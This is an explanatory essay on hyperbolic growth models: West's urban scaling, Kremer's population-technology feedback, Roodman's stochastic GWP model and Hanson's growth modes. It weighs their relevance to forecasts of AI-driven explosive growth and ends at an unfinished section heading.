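# Geoffrey West's growth model compared with the explosive-growth forecasts of Roodman and Davidson

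## Growth that speeds up with size, and Kremer's explanation of it

Several researchers have modelled human history as a process in which the percentage growth rate rises as the population or economy gets larger. Geoffrey West, a theoretical physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, applies this idea to cities and economies, and argues that they avoid collapse only through major innovations, which must come at ever shorter intervals. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer explained the acceleration of world population by a feedback between the number of people and the number of inventions. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), David Roodman fitted one accelerating curve to twelve thousand years of gross world product (GWP), the world's annual output of goods and services. Tom Davidson, Roodman's colleague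 at the funder Open Philanthropy, argues that artificial intelligence could raise GWP growth to 30% a year. The economist Robin Hanson divides the same history into a few long eras of roughly steady growth, each much faster than the one before.

West's equation closely resembles the economists'. Whether his account of cities has any bearing on forecasts of AI-driven explosive growth depends on whether the mechanisms behind the equations also agree. West and the two forecasters do not seem to have responded to each other in print, so anyone comparing them has to work from their equations and data.

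### The common equation

Let y stand for the size of a population or an economy. The equation is

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

where s is a constant and B is the scale exponent. Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate, s·y^B. If B is zero, the rate stays at s whatever the size. That is exponential growth, with a fixed doubling time. If B is above zero, the rate rises with size, and the growth is hyperbolic.

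The solution is easiest to find by following y^(−B), a quantity that shrinks as y grows. Under the equation it falls by the same amount, sB, every year:

y^(−B) = y0^(−B) − sBt, or y = (y0^(−B) − sBt)^(−1/B)

A quantity that falls by a fixed amount each year reaches zero on a definite date, and when y^(−B) is zero, y is infinite. Mathematicians call that date a finite-time singularity. Since the growth rate at the start is s·y0^B, the wait comes to

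time left = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

Take B = 1 and growth that starts at 1% a year. The singularity is then 100 years away.

| Years elapsed | Size, B = 1 | Growth rate, B = 1 | Size, steady 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 2% | 1.6 |
| 75 | 4 | 4% | 2.1 |
| 87.5 | 8 | 8% | 2.4 |
| 100 | infinite | infinite | 2.7 |

Each doubling takes half as long as the previous one, so infinitely many of them fit into a century. A smaller B delays the singularity but doesn't prevent it. With Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for GWP, an economy growing at 1% would reach the singularity in about 180 years. West's value of B for cities is lower still. Johansen and Sornette (2001) point out in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that any positive exponent is enough to produce a singularity.

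### Doomsday, 13 November 2026

Three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, first fitted this equation to human population in *Doomsday* (1960). Crowding usually slows the growth of animal populations. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, compete for food until their number levels off. They proposed that in a species able to communicate, the growth rate might instead rise with population, because members form coalitions until the whole population plays as one player against nature.

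They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted the curve by least squares. The result corresponds to a B of about 1.01 and a singularity at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The estimates lay about 7% off the curve on average. They calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years using the figures available in his day. Extended backwards, the curve puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

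The precise day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), notes that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Von Foerster and colleagues ended by proposing a remedy, a "peoplo-stat" that would hold families to slightly more than two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's “doomsday” equation*, takes this as evidence that they never expected doomsday to arrive.

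The date has now passed. Gibbs reports a world population above 8 billion, whereas the 1960 formula gives roughly 200 billion for the start of 2026. According to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

Yet the formula's population totals stayed close to the actual figures until about 1993, a quarter of a century after the growth rate peaked. In the 1960s the formula predicted growth of about 1.6% a year, while actual growth was 2.0% by Kremer's figures, so population ran ahead of the curve. By the 1980s the formula predicted about 2.4% and actual growth was 1.8%, but the earlier lead took until the 1990s to disappear. When world population reached 6 billion in 1999, the formula gave about 6.8 billion. A curve can thus keep fitting the level of a series after the process that produced the fit has ended, which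 is a reason for caution with any hyperbolic curve that still seems to fit. Fertility had changed, and Cohen's explanation, in Gibbs, is that von Foerster made no allowance for people choosing to have fewer children.

### From people to ideas and back

Von Foerster and colleagues assumed that the population growth rate rises with population size, and only sketched a reason. Kremer derived this relationship from two assumptions about technology and income.

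Let p be population, and let A be the level of technology, meaning how much a given workforce can produce on a given area of land. The amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the last:

output = A·p^α, with α between 0 and 1

Output per head is therefore A/p^(1−α). It rises with better technology and falls with crowding.

The first assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. Whenever income per head exceeds some subsistence level m, population grows until income is back at m. Setting A/p^(1−α) equal to m and solving for population gives

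p = (A/m)^(1/(1−α))

Better technology increases the population but doesn't make people richer. If α is two thirds, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people.

The other assumption concerns invention. Each person has the same chance of thinking of something useful, however many others there are. An idea is also what economists call nonrival: one farmer's use of a better plough design does not stop another from using it, and the design costs no more to invent for a billion users than for a thousand. Twice as many people therefore make twice as many inventions, and everybody can use all of them. With g for research productivity per person,

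growth rate of A = g·p

Now the two variables collapse into one. Because m and α do not change, the population formula implies that population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Substituting g·p for the growth rate of technology leaves

dp/dt = [g/(1−α)]·p²

This is the common equation with B = 1 and s = g/(1−α). Technology no longer appears because, at subsistence, its level can be calculated from the size of the population.

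The exact value of B depends on how research works. Kremer considers a more general rule, due to the economist Charles Jones, in which new technology per year equals g·p^ψ·A^φ. The exponent ψ measures how research output responds to the number of people, and φ how it responds to what they already know. The scale exponent then becomes

B = ψ − (1−α)(1−φ)

If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, φ is zero and a given number of inventors achieves ever smaller percentage gains. With ψ at 1, B falls to α, or about two thirds, but growth still accelerates towards a singularity. Diminishing returns to research therefore don't by themselves rule out hyperbolic growth, provided that the number of researchers keeps rising with output.

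### A million years of population

To test the model, Kremer compiled world population figures from one million BC to 1990. The figures before 10,000 BC come from the ecologist Edward Deevey, most of the later ones from the historical atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and those from 1920 on mainly from the United Nations.

| Year | Population (millions) | Yearly growth until the next estimate |
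|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

Population growth stopped or reversed during the Mongol conquests, during the Black Death, and again during the Thirty Years' War and the fall of the Ming dynasty. Over longer periods, though, it sped up well before industrialization, from about 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1 to 0.073% a year between AD 1 and 1600.

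If technology advanced independently of population, the population growth rate would be unrelated to the number of people. Kremer found that growth was about half a percentage point a year higher for each additional billion people, with an intercept close to zero, as his model implies. When he estimated the exponent from data up to 1960, he got B = 1.22, with a standard error of 0.112. Three other fits, with different weights or with data up to 1980, gave 0.91, 1.03 and 1.43. Kremer advises treating these estimates with caution, because quite different exponents fit almost equally well. At the 2% growth of the 1960s, the singularity would be 55 years away with an exponent of 0.91 and 35 years away with an exponent of 1.43.

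The early figures are rough because those from before about 200 BC are based on archaeology and anthropology. Kremer argues that random errors would tend to hide the relation rather than create it. McEvedy and Jones thought population jumped after great inventions and then levelled off, so their guesses were unlikely to favour his model.

A harder problem is that the same curve could have another cause. If existing technology made further advances easy enough, technological growth would accelerate whatever the number of people, and population would follow. Kremer calculates that this would require a φ of about 4. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, so with φ at 4 its growth rate should have risen eightfold, but no such increase occurred.

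### Five regions cut off by the sea

Comparing modern countries cannot show whether population drives invention, because ideas cross borders. Kremer notes that Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but was far richer, because it could use what the rest of the world had invented. He therefore compared regions that became isolated from each other at the end of the last ice age. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded land bridges and almost ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. If each region began with similar technology and a population in proportion to its land, the larger ones should have progressed faster.

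By 1500, the five regions ranked in the same order by technology as by area. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers with boomerangs and polished stone tools, which the Tasmanians lacked. On Flinders Island, which covers about 680 square kilometres, the last inhabitants had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. The chance of all five matching that order at random is 1 in 120. Population density also fell steeply with area, from 4.85 people per square kilometre in the Old World to 0.36 in the Americas and 0.026 in Australia. Tasmania breaks the pattern, with an estimate between 0.018 and 0.074, though Kremer points out that over half of Australia is desert.

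Kremer's model predicts the order of the regions' population densities better than the sizes of the gaps between them. To reproduce the density of the Old World, Kremer had to set the growth constant s about six times higher than his world regressions suggest, and the model then gives the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, a sixth of the estimate. Different guesses about the starting populations remove much of the difference between the model and the estimate. With only five cases, the test also cannot separate the effect of population size from other advantages of a large landmass, such as more plants and animals fit for domestication. The test is good evidence that isolation and small populations slow technology down, but it provides little evidence about the value of B.

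### Why the loop broke

Kremer knew that his simple equation leads to an infinite population, and that growth had slowed since the 1960s. His fuller model drops the assumption that population adjusts to income at once. Population can grow only so fast, while the growth rate of technology keeps rising with population. At some point population can no longer keep up with technology, and income per person begins to rise. Higher income at first lowers deaths and speeds population growth. Later it lowers births, because parents' time becomes more valuable and education becomes a larger part of children's lives.

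Extra output then stops producing extra people, which breaks one of the two links in the feedback. If population levels off, technology grows at a constant rate at best, and more slowly if φ is below 1. Prosperity thus removes the singularity from the model, without famine or crowding. The singularity could return if there were some other way to turn output into inventors, which is the role of AI in Davidson's argument.

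### What an infinite answer can mean

Johansen and Sornette interpret the infinity differently. They argue that a singularity in physics is an idealisation that never occurs in nature but signals a change of regime, such as a material breaking. Real systems depart from the idealised curve before they reach infinity. A coin spinning down on a table, for example, wobbles faster and faster towards an infinite rate until friction stops it. Johansen and Sornette fitted world population and stock market indices and estimated a critical date of 2052, plus or minus 10 years. On this view, the slowdown in population growth, which they date from 1970, is such a departure. It began about 80 years before the critical date, or 4% of the two thousand years their data cover.

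The date deserves little trust. It comes from a curve with added oscillations, and the margin of 10 years reflects the spread among fits to different stretches of the population data, excluding the fit to data ending in 1970, which disagreed with the others. A plain hyperbolic curve fitted to the same population series gave 2078, with an exponent equivalent to a B of only about 0.5. The appeal to friction also makes the claim hard to refute, because both faster and slower growth can be counted as support for it.

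The singularity can also be read more modestly, without an analogy with physics. A population cannot become infinite, so if one has been growing hyperbolically, the equation must stop describing it before the singularity. The date therefore limits how long the equation can hold, but does not predict what will end it. Von Foerster's doomsday fits this reading, because population growth fell behind the formula in the 1970s, some fifty years ahead of the date. Johansen and Sornette go further and argue that no new technology of the familiar kind could avert the change of regime, since invention drives the acceleration. West starts from a similar singularity but argues that innovation postpones it.

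## West's model of cities, singularities and innovation resets

West's argument starts from a comparison of cities of different sizes. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, collected figures on wages, patents, crime, roads and other features of cities in the United States, Europe and China. West was one of the five authors. For each quantity Y, they fitted a power of the city's population N:

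Y = Y0·N^β

Y0 is a constant. If β is 1, a city with twice the population has twice as much of the quantity. If β is above 1, it has more than twice as much, which researchers call superlinear scaling.

| Quantity | Cities and year | β | 95% range | Change per person when population doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New patents | US, 2001 | 1.27 | 1.25–1.29 | +21% |
| Serious crimes | US, 2003 | 1.16 | 1.11–1.18 | +12% |
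| GDP | China, 2002 | 1.15 | 1.06–1.23 | +11% |
| Total wages | US, 2002 | 1.12 | 1.09–1.13 | +9% |
| Housing units | US, 1990 | 1.00 | 0.99–1.01 | 0% |
| Road surface | Germany, 2002 | 0.83 | 0.74–0.92 | −11% |
| Petrol stations | US, 2001 | 0.77 | 0.74–0.81 | −15% |

Housing and other individual needs rise in proportion to population, while infrastructure rises more slowly because more people share it. Wealth, invention, crime and infectious disease rise faster than population, with exponents of roughly 1.1 to 1.3. In *Why New York Is Just an Average City* (Nautilus), West puts the gain at about 15% for every doubling of population, but an exponent of 1.15 gives only 11% more per person.

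### Contacts between people

Bettencourt and colleagues attribute the extra output of large cities to social contact. A larger city offers more people to trade with, learn from and rob, although nobody has time to meet them all. In their supporting information, Bettencourt and colleagues turn this idea into a rough estimate of β. If everyone in a city knew everyone else, there would be N(N−1)/2 contacts, and β would be about 2. They suppose instead that a resident of the largest city has P times as many productive contacts as a resident of the smallest town, and that output is proportional to contacts. If the largest city has ten million times the population of the smallest town, then

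β = 1 + log P / log 10,000,000

Values of P from 10 to 100 give a β of about 1.14 to 1.28. This range agrees with the measurements, but P is a guess, so the estimate shows only that the explanation is plausible.

Phone records offer more direct support. *Urban Scaling*, a review of the field (Goff 2026), reports that call volume rises with the 1.10 power of city size in both Portugal and the United Kingdom. A later theory that derives β from travel and infrastructure predicts 7/6, or about 1.17, but Bettencourt (2013) measured 1.126 ± 0.023 for the output of US metropolitan areas.

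### The growth equation

To get from output to growth, Bettencourt and colleagues assume that a city uses its resources in two ways. Maintaining each resident costs R a year, and adding a new one costs E:

Y = R·N + E·dN/dt

Replacing Y with Y0·N^β and rearranging gives West's growth equation:

dN/dt = (Y0/E)·N^β − (R/E)·N

Its behaviour is easier to see after dividing by N:

growth rate = (Y0·N^(β−1) − R)/E

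The first term in the brackets is output per person. If β is below 1, output per person falls as the city grows, and growth stops when it just covers maintenance, at a population of (Y0/R)^(1/(1−β)). Animals grow in the same way because their metabolic rate rises only as the 3/4 power of body mass. If β equals 1, output per person stays constant and growth is exponential, at a rate of (Y0 − R)/E.

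When β is above 1, each new resident raises the output of all the others. Without the maintenance term, West's equation reduces to the common equation with s = Y0/E and B = β − 1, so growth is hyperbolic.

Accelerating growth also requires a minimum size. The city grows only if output per person exceeds maintenance:

Y0·N^(β−1) > R, so N > (R/Y0)^(1/(β−1))

A city below this threshold shrinks, which lowers output per person further, so the city keeps shrinking until it collapses. The paper's main text reverses the inequality where it introduces unbounded growth, but the supporting information has it right.

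Under the growth equation alone, a city above the threshold stays above it and grows all the way to the singularity. West says in interviews that the equations lead to stagnation and collapse before then, but collapse requires a further assumption, which the paper states in words, that resources are limited and will eventually run short. In the equation, a shortage would lower Y0 or raise R until the threshold exceeds the city's size.

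The paper takes E/R, the time a person needs to become productive, to be about 20 years. A city growing at 2% a year then produces 1.4 times what it needs for maintenance, so a shortage would have to cause a lasting fall of more than 29% in Y0 to make the city shrink. The equation doesn't determine when such a fall would happen.

### Innovation on an accelerating treadmill

Bettencourt and colleagues argue that a city needs a major innovation to avoid collapse. The innovation resets the initial conditions and parameters of the equation and begins a new cycle of accelerating growth, which leads to its own singularity. In their model, the time available in each cycle is proportional to 1/N^(β−1), where N is the population at the start of the cycle, so a larger city needs its next innovation sooner.

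They estimate that a city of a million people has about 50 years before it reaches a singularity, and that actual cycles must be shorter. This figure is too low for most cities. The last step of their formula drops the factor R/Y0, which assumes that a person living alone produces just enough to survive. With β at 1.1, the value that reproduces their 50 years, this assumption implies that a city of a million grows 15% a year. At 2% growth, the full formula gives 250 years.

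West developed the argument for a general audience in his book *Scale* (2017). Physics Today's review of the book, *An intriguing take on complexity*, notes that he draws on Johansen and Sornette for the claim that explosive growth cannot last. West returned to the argument in a 2020 podcast, the Santa Fe Institute's *Geoffrey West on Scaling, Open-Ended Growth, and Accelerating Crisis/Innovation Cycles*. His examples of resets include the Industrial Revolution, the discovery of oil, the car, the telephone and the computer. He compares society to someone on an accelerating treadmill who must keep jumping to another that accelerates even faster. Eventually people would have to invent something like the internet every eight months, then every six, which West considers absurd.

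The exponents alone imply a much gentler acceleration. With β at 1.15, a tenfold increase in size shortens the interval between innovations by 29%. Size would have to increase about a billionfold for the interval to fall from 15 years to eight months. In West's model, the interval could shrink this much with less growth only if the innovations themselves changed the parameters.

### New York and other growing cities

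The paper's main historical evidence for the cycles is the population of New York's metropolitan area from 1780 to 2004. The growth rate rose during several successively shorter periods, separated by brief slowdowns. For each period, Bettencourt and colleagues calculated the time to the singularity and compared it with the population at the start. The results fit their formula with β = 1.09. They also cite Kremer's work on world population as consistent with the cycles, although his model has no resets.

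The New York data show that growth can accelerate, slow and accelerate again. They are weak evidence that innovation caused each recovery, because the paper does not match the periods to particular innovations, and a single city has only a few periods to fit.

Evidence from many cities is less favourable. If all cities followed West's equation with the same parameters, larger ones would grow faster. *Large cities lose their growth advantage as countries urbanize* (Musso, Rybski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with satellite-based data for 99 countries from 1975 to 2025 and US census data from 1850 to 2020. Dirk Helbing co-wrote both this paper and the 2007 one. The paper found that large cities grow fastest early in a country's urbanization, but that cities of all sizes later grow at similar rates. In the more urbanized countries, cities of over a million people grew no faster than the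 national average. The paper's definition of a city separates some suburbs from the centre and so understates the growth of large cities, but using commuting areas instead did not change the overall pattern. West's equation therefore fits the early phase of urbanization better than the later one.

### Restarting the equation

The idea of a reset also has a problem that more data would not resolve. In West's equation, growth depends only on present size and the parameters, so there is no elapsed time to reset. The following calculation, which is in neither the paper nor the interview, leaves out maintenance for simplicity.

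Take B = 0.15 and growth of 2% a year. The singularity is 1/(0.15 × 0.02) = 333 years away. After 33 years the city has doubled in size, its growth rate is 2.22%, and 300 years remain. Now suppose that an innovation restarts the equation at that size:

| Change at the restart | Growth rate | Years to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.22% | 300 |
| Y0 rises by 10% | 2.44% | 273 |
| Y0 falls by 10% | 2.00% | 334 |
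| β falls to 1.10, growth rate unchanged | 2.22% | 451 |

Restarting the model with the same parameters does not change the date of the singularity. An innovation that makes people more productive, as most of West's examples did, raises Y0 and brings the singularity nearer. To postpone it, an innovation would have to slow growth or weaken the link between size and output. If E/R is 20, including maintenance shortens the wait for the first singularity from 333 to 167 years, but a restart with the same parameters still does not change the date.

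In the paper, the parameters change at each reset, and every cycle has its own values of E, R and starting population, but there is no rule for how they change. This also weakens the prediction that innovations must come ever faster. The intervals between innovations shrink in proportion to 1/N^(β−1) only if the parameters stay the same from one cycle to the next, in which case the resets do not postpone the singularity. Otherwise, the intervals could become shorter or longer.

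West's account works better if a shortage has already slowed the city's growth. An innovation that ends the shortage then lets growth accelerate again, with a singularity that comes later than the original one because of the slowdown. In this version, innovation prevents collapse but does not postpone the singularity. New York's pattern of accelerations separated by slowdowns fits this version.

### Comparing cities is not following one

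The growth equation describes one city over time, but its exponents come from comparing many cities at one date. Depersin and Barthelemy (2017), in *From global scaling to the dynamics of individual cities*, tested whether individual cities follow the cross-city pattern as they grow, using traffic delays in 101 US cities from 1982 to 2014. Pooling all cities and years gave an exponent of 1.36. About 30% of the cities each followed their own power law, with an average exponent of 2.46. Another 40% changed abruptly from one pattern to another, and in some of these, delays per driver stopped rising or fell as the number of drivers grew. A city's delays depended on its history as well as its size. Depersin and Barthelemy point out that central Paris in 1840 and Phoenix in 1990 both had about a million inhabitants, but nobody would expect them to develop alike.

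The gap is even wider for wages. Marquis and Barthelemy (2026), in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, found an exponent of about 1.13 across 363 US metropolitan areas, but an average exponent between 4 and 5 within individual cities from 1969 to 2015.

Bettencourt, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *The interpretation of urban scaling analysis in time*, had already offered an explanation for such high values. Wages rise over time in cities of every size, for reasons unrelated to their growth. An exponent measured over time mixes this general rise with the effect of size:

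exponent over time ≈ β + (yearly growth of Y0)/(yearly growth of population)

If wages per person rise by 3.5% a year everywhere and a city's population grows by 1%, the measured exponent is about 4.6 when β is 1.13. Data from 5,507 Brazilian municipalities partly support this explanation. *On the relation between Transversal and Longitudinal Scaling in Cities* (Ribeiro, Meirelles and colleagues, 2019) found that individual exponents varied, but their average approached the exponent across cities once outside influences were removed and only cities growing fast enough were considered. Marquis and Barthelemy object that the agreement appears only after removing the national trend, so it does not describe what happens in any city.

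The explanation supports using β to measure the effect of size, but it raises a problem for West's growth equation. In the example, the city's own growth raises wages per person by only 0.13% a year, while the general trend raises them by 3.5%. The equation keeps Y0 constant within each cycle, so it leaves out the larger effect.

### How certain is the exponent?

The measured relationship between a city's population and its output can depend on where researchers draw the city's boundary. In *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2013) divided England and Wales into cities in more than 20,000 ways by varying the minimum density, the share of commuters and the minimum population. Total income rose in proportion to population in every case. Patents rose more than proportionally when the researchers included every settlement of over 10,000 people, but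 not clearly so when they raised the minimum to 50,000. London does better than expected for its size, and they suggest that it may belong to a separate class of world cities.

The singularity depends more on the shape of the curve than on the exact exponent. Shalizi (2011), in *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies*, reanalysed the output of 366 US metropolitan areas and found an exponent of 1.12, close to the original. The power law accounted for 96% of the variation in total output, but population would account for 94% even if it had no effect on output per person, because larger cities have larger totals whatever their productivity. The power law accounted for only 24% of the variation in output per person, about the same as a logarithmic curve (23%) and slightly less than a curve that levels off (26%).

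These curves lead to very different growth in West's equation. If output per person levels off, growth becomes exponential in large cities. If it rises with the logarithm of population, growth keeps accelerating but never reaches infinity at a finite date. The US data therefore cannot show whether there is a singularity.

Larger cities might also be richer for reasons other than invention. In the 133 cities with complete data, Shalizi found that population had no detectable effect on output per person after allowing for the share of four industries, including finance and management. Specialists in these fields gather in large cities because they need many customers. Patents are a doubtful measure of innovation, since Arcaute and colleagues found that some English and Welsh cities of over 180,000 people had no patents in ten years.

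Goff reports that Leitão and colleagues tested 15 datasets with several statistical methods and still found superlinear scaling for GDP in the United States and Brazil. The causal effect of size is probably smaller than the raw exponents suggest, because productive people move to productive places. Goff describes a French study by Combes and colleagues in which correcting for this and other biases reduced the exponent for the effect of density on wages from 0.05 to 0.02. If B were as low as 0.02, an economy growing at 2% would be 2,500 years from the singularity, though the French estimate is for density rather than population.

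### West's hope for cultural innovation

In the Santa Fe Institute interview, West says that the treadmill left him despondent until he realized that he had been equating innovation with technology. A cultural change could also count as an innovation, and might free society from its dependence on open-ended growth. He says no one knows whether people could keep a high standard of living and a supply of new ideas without growth. He takes hope from the election of Donald Trump, which he considers harmful, because it showed him that political norms can change in less than a year. He suggests that a leader with similar appeal and opposite values might persuade people to accept limited growth, but calls this a fantasy and distinguishes it from his scientific work.

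The growth equation allows such an outcome. It assumes that a city spends everything beyond a fixed maintenance cost on adding people. If residents spent the surplus on themselves instead, R would rise and population growth would slow, much as prosperity stops population growth in Kremer's fuller model. In their supporting information, Bettencourt and colleagues consider a related case in which maintenance costs rise with a higher power of population than output does. The population then settles at a stable level without further innovations, even with β above 1.

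Their data give some reason to doubt that maintenance costs per person are fixed, since housing costs rise faster than population, roughly in step with wealth. If all maintenance costs rose in step with output, growth would be slower but would still lead to a singularity. Only costs that rose faster than output would prevent the singularity.

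## One accelerating curve or a series of jumps

West's growth equation reappears, with different numbers, in Roodman's model of the world economy. Roodman let y stand for GWP and assumed that it changes according to

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B) + δ·y + random shocks

The term s·y^(1+B) is the common equation. In the term δ·y, δ is negative and represents depreciation, the gradual loss of the economy's inputs to production. West's maintenance term enters his equation in the same way, so without the shocks the two equations have the same form, with δ in place of −R/E.

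West attributes the acceleration to larger cities giving people more contacts, while Roodman attributes it to the economy reinvesting part of its output in everything that produces output, including technology. In Roodman's example, an economy with one unit each of labour, machines, skills and technology produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it doubles all four. Doubling labour, machines and skills would raise output to two units, and doubling technology as well raises it to four. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each stock grows by four units instead of one, from two to six, and output rises ninefold, to 36. In standard growth models, technology is assumed to improve at a fixed rate however much the economy invests in it, so this acceleration doesn't occur.

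### What the random shocks add

Roodman's data begin in 10,000 BC, with 4 million people producing $400 each at 1990 prices, or $1.6 billion in all. They end in 2019 with a gross world product of $73.6 trillion.

In Roodman's model, a shock affects everything that follows, whereas an ordinary curve fit treats each departure from the curve as an error with no effect on later values. A plague that reduces GWP in the model also reduces the growth rate, and so delays later growth. The simulations therefore produce a range of possible histories. In one, the economy explodes before 3000 BC, while in others it still has not exploded by AD 5000.

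Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In half of the histories simulated from its 2019 level, GWP reaches infinity by 2047. The 95% range for that median is ±16 years, assuming the model is right.

With Roodman's estimates, the probability that no explosion ever comes is about 10^−69. To avoid one, the economy would have to shrink until depreciation exceeded investment, which happens below a GWP of about $69 million, the output of some 170,000 people at subsistence. The probability is tiny because the present economy is far above that threshold. It doesn't account for the possibility that the equation will stop holding.

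The threshold is so low because the estimated depreciation rate is only 0.003% a year, and could be zero. Roodman considers such a low rate implausible for machines or skills, but reasonable if ideas are what matters in the long run. West's figure of 20 years for E/R implies a maintenance rate of 5% a year.

The predicted explosion date is sensitive to the choice of data. Using annual figures after 1950, instead of one per decade, lowers B to 0.43 and moves the median to 2073. Adding three estimates from before 10,000 BC to the series with one figure per decade moves the median to 2041. When Roodman ended the series in 2000, the median was 2031, 16 years earlier than with data through 2019. With an alternative GWP series by the economist Brad De Long, also ending in 2000, the median was 2022.

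### Surprised by industry, then by its slowdown

Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to the data before a given date and comparing its predictions with what happened next. If the model were right, actual GWP would fall evenly across the predicted range. Instead, GWP was above the 90th percentile of that range in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and all four observations since 1990 were low. The model did not predict the speed of industrialization or the steady growth of recent decades.

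A simpler comparison shows the same pattern. The last column below gives the growth rate at the start of each period, calculated from Roodman's final estimates with the shocks left out.

| Period | Actual yearly growth | Growth rate from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 0.005% | 0.016% |
| 5000–1000 BC | 0.06% | 0.02% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 0.13% | 0.08% |
| AD 1–1000 | 0.04% | 0.16% |
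| 1000–1500 | 0.17% | 0.20% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.19% | 0.32% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| 1950–1970 | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| 1990–2000 | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| 2000–2010 | 3.8% | 4.9% |
| 2010–2019 | 3.5% | 6.0% |

For 2020, the equation gives growth of about 7%, twice the previous decade's actual average of 3.5%. It calculates growth from the size of the economy and doesn't use the recent growth rate. The choice of growth rate changes the explosion date by decades. At 7% growth, the time-left formula gives 25 years from 2019, or 2044, close to Roodman's 2047. At 3.5%, it gives 52 years, or 2071, and at 3% it gives 61 years, or 2080.

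These later dates would be too late if the recent slowdown proved temporary. But Kremer's account suggests the slowdown could last, because higher output no longer leads to more people.

The size of the shocks is another weakness of Roodman's model. He tied them to the growth terms to keep the mathematics solvable, and he warns that this may misjudge how random history has been. His estimates imply shocks of about 10% in a typical year at the 2019 level of GWP, but GWP fell by only 0.7% in 2009, during the financial crisis. A decade of slow growth is not very unlikely in a model with such large shocks, so Roodman's test probably understates how far recent growth has departed from the curve.

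### From explosion to collapse

Roodman doesn't expect GWP to become infinite. The equation assumes that innovations arrive in a continuous stream and spread instantly, which may be close enough to the truth at 1% growth a year but not at 1% an hour, because new ideas take time to adopt. These delays would keep GWP finite, though it could still become enormous, and Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of such growth. The model also keeps investment shares fixed, whereas people would change their behaviour as growth accelerated, and it leaves out the limited flow of energy from the sun and the earth's interior.

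To explore such limits, Roodman simulated an economy with five inputs: technology A, machines K, population P, skills H and natural resources R. Output is

Y = A·K^0.3·P^0.3·H^0.3·R^0.1

If the stock of resources is fixed, the economy still explodes. In another version, resources renew themselves by 0.1% a year, but production uses them up in proportion to output. The slow renewal at first brings the takeoff forward by about a thousand years, but then output grows so fast that resources run out and production falls to zero.

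There is so little warning because the exponent on resources in the formula is only 0.1. Losing half of the resources reduces output by 7%, and losing 99% reduces it by 37%. Growth in the other inputs can offset these reductions until almost no resources are left. Output then falls to zero with the resources because it is the product of all five inputs.

West has to assume the shortages that lead to collapse, whereas Roodman's variant includes depletion in its equations, and the acceleration causes the collapse. Technological progress doesn't prevent it, because technology there raises output without reducing the resources used per unit of output. West's innovations would have to reduce that use, for example by replacing a scarce fuel. Roodman mentions a switch to climate-safe energy as a possible escape, and hopes the simulated collapse is unrealistic because people would respond in time.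 He chose the resource figures for illustration, so the simulation shows that accelerating growth can end in collapse, but not how likely this is.

### Hanson's three growth modes

The surprises in Roodman's test are what we would expect if growth had jumped to a new rate with industrialization. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) divided two million years of world output into growth modes, long eras in which output grows at a roughly constant rate. His preferred version, in a 2000 revision, has three modes.

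| Mode | Doubling time | Becomes dominant | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 |

Farming output grew about 250 times as fast as hunting output, and industry grows about 140 times as fast as farming. A new mode begins as a small part of the economy but grows faster than the rest, so it eventually makes up most of the total and the whole economy grows at the new rate. Hanson suggests that a mode may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, or that a larger economy has more chances to discover one.

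Hanson combined an old mode x with a new mode y using the formula (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). A high value of a makes the transition sudden, and a value near zero makes it gradual. He estimated a at 2.4 for farming, which makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. He estimated it at 0.094 for industry. Industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and factories made better farm tools.

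Hanson estimates that the industrial transition is only half complete, which implies growth of about 5.5% in 2020 and a later rise to 11%. His model therefore also overestimates recent growth, although part of the gap comes from his data. He used De Long's series, whose allowance for improvements in the quality of goods adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth between 1800 and 2000.

If the next mode speeds up growth by as much as earlier ones did, output will double about every one to two weeks. Hanson writes in a later abstract that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days within the next century. The date of the next transition is even less certain. Hanson first assumed that industry would last for as many doublings as farming or hunting, which put the transition in 1976 or 1996, both before he finished the revision. Other assumptions gave dates from 2067 to 2120.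 There is little basis for choosing among them, because the only evidence is two past transitions between economic modes and, as a third point of comparison, an earlier era of growing animal brains.

### The three shapes

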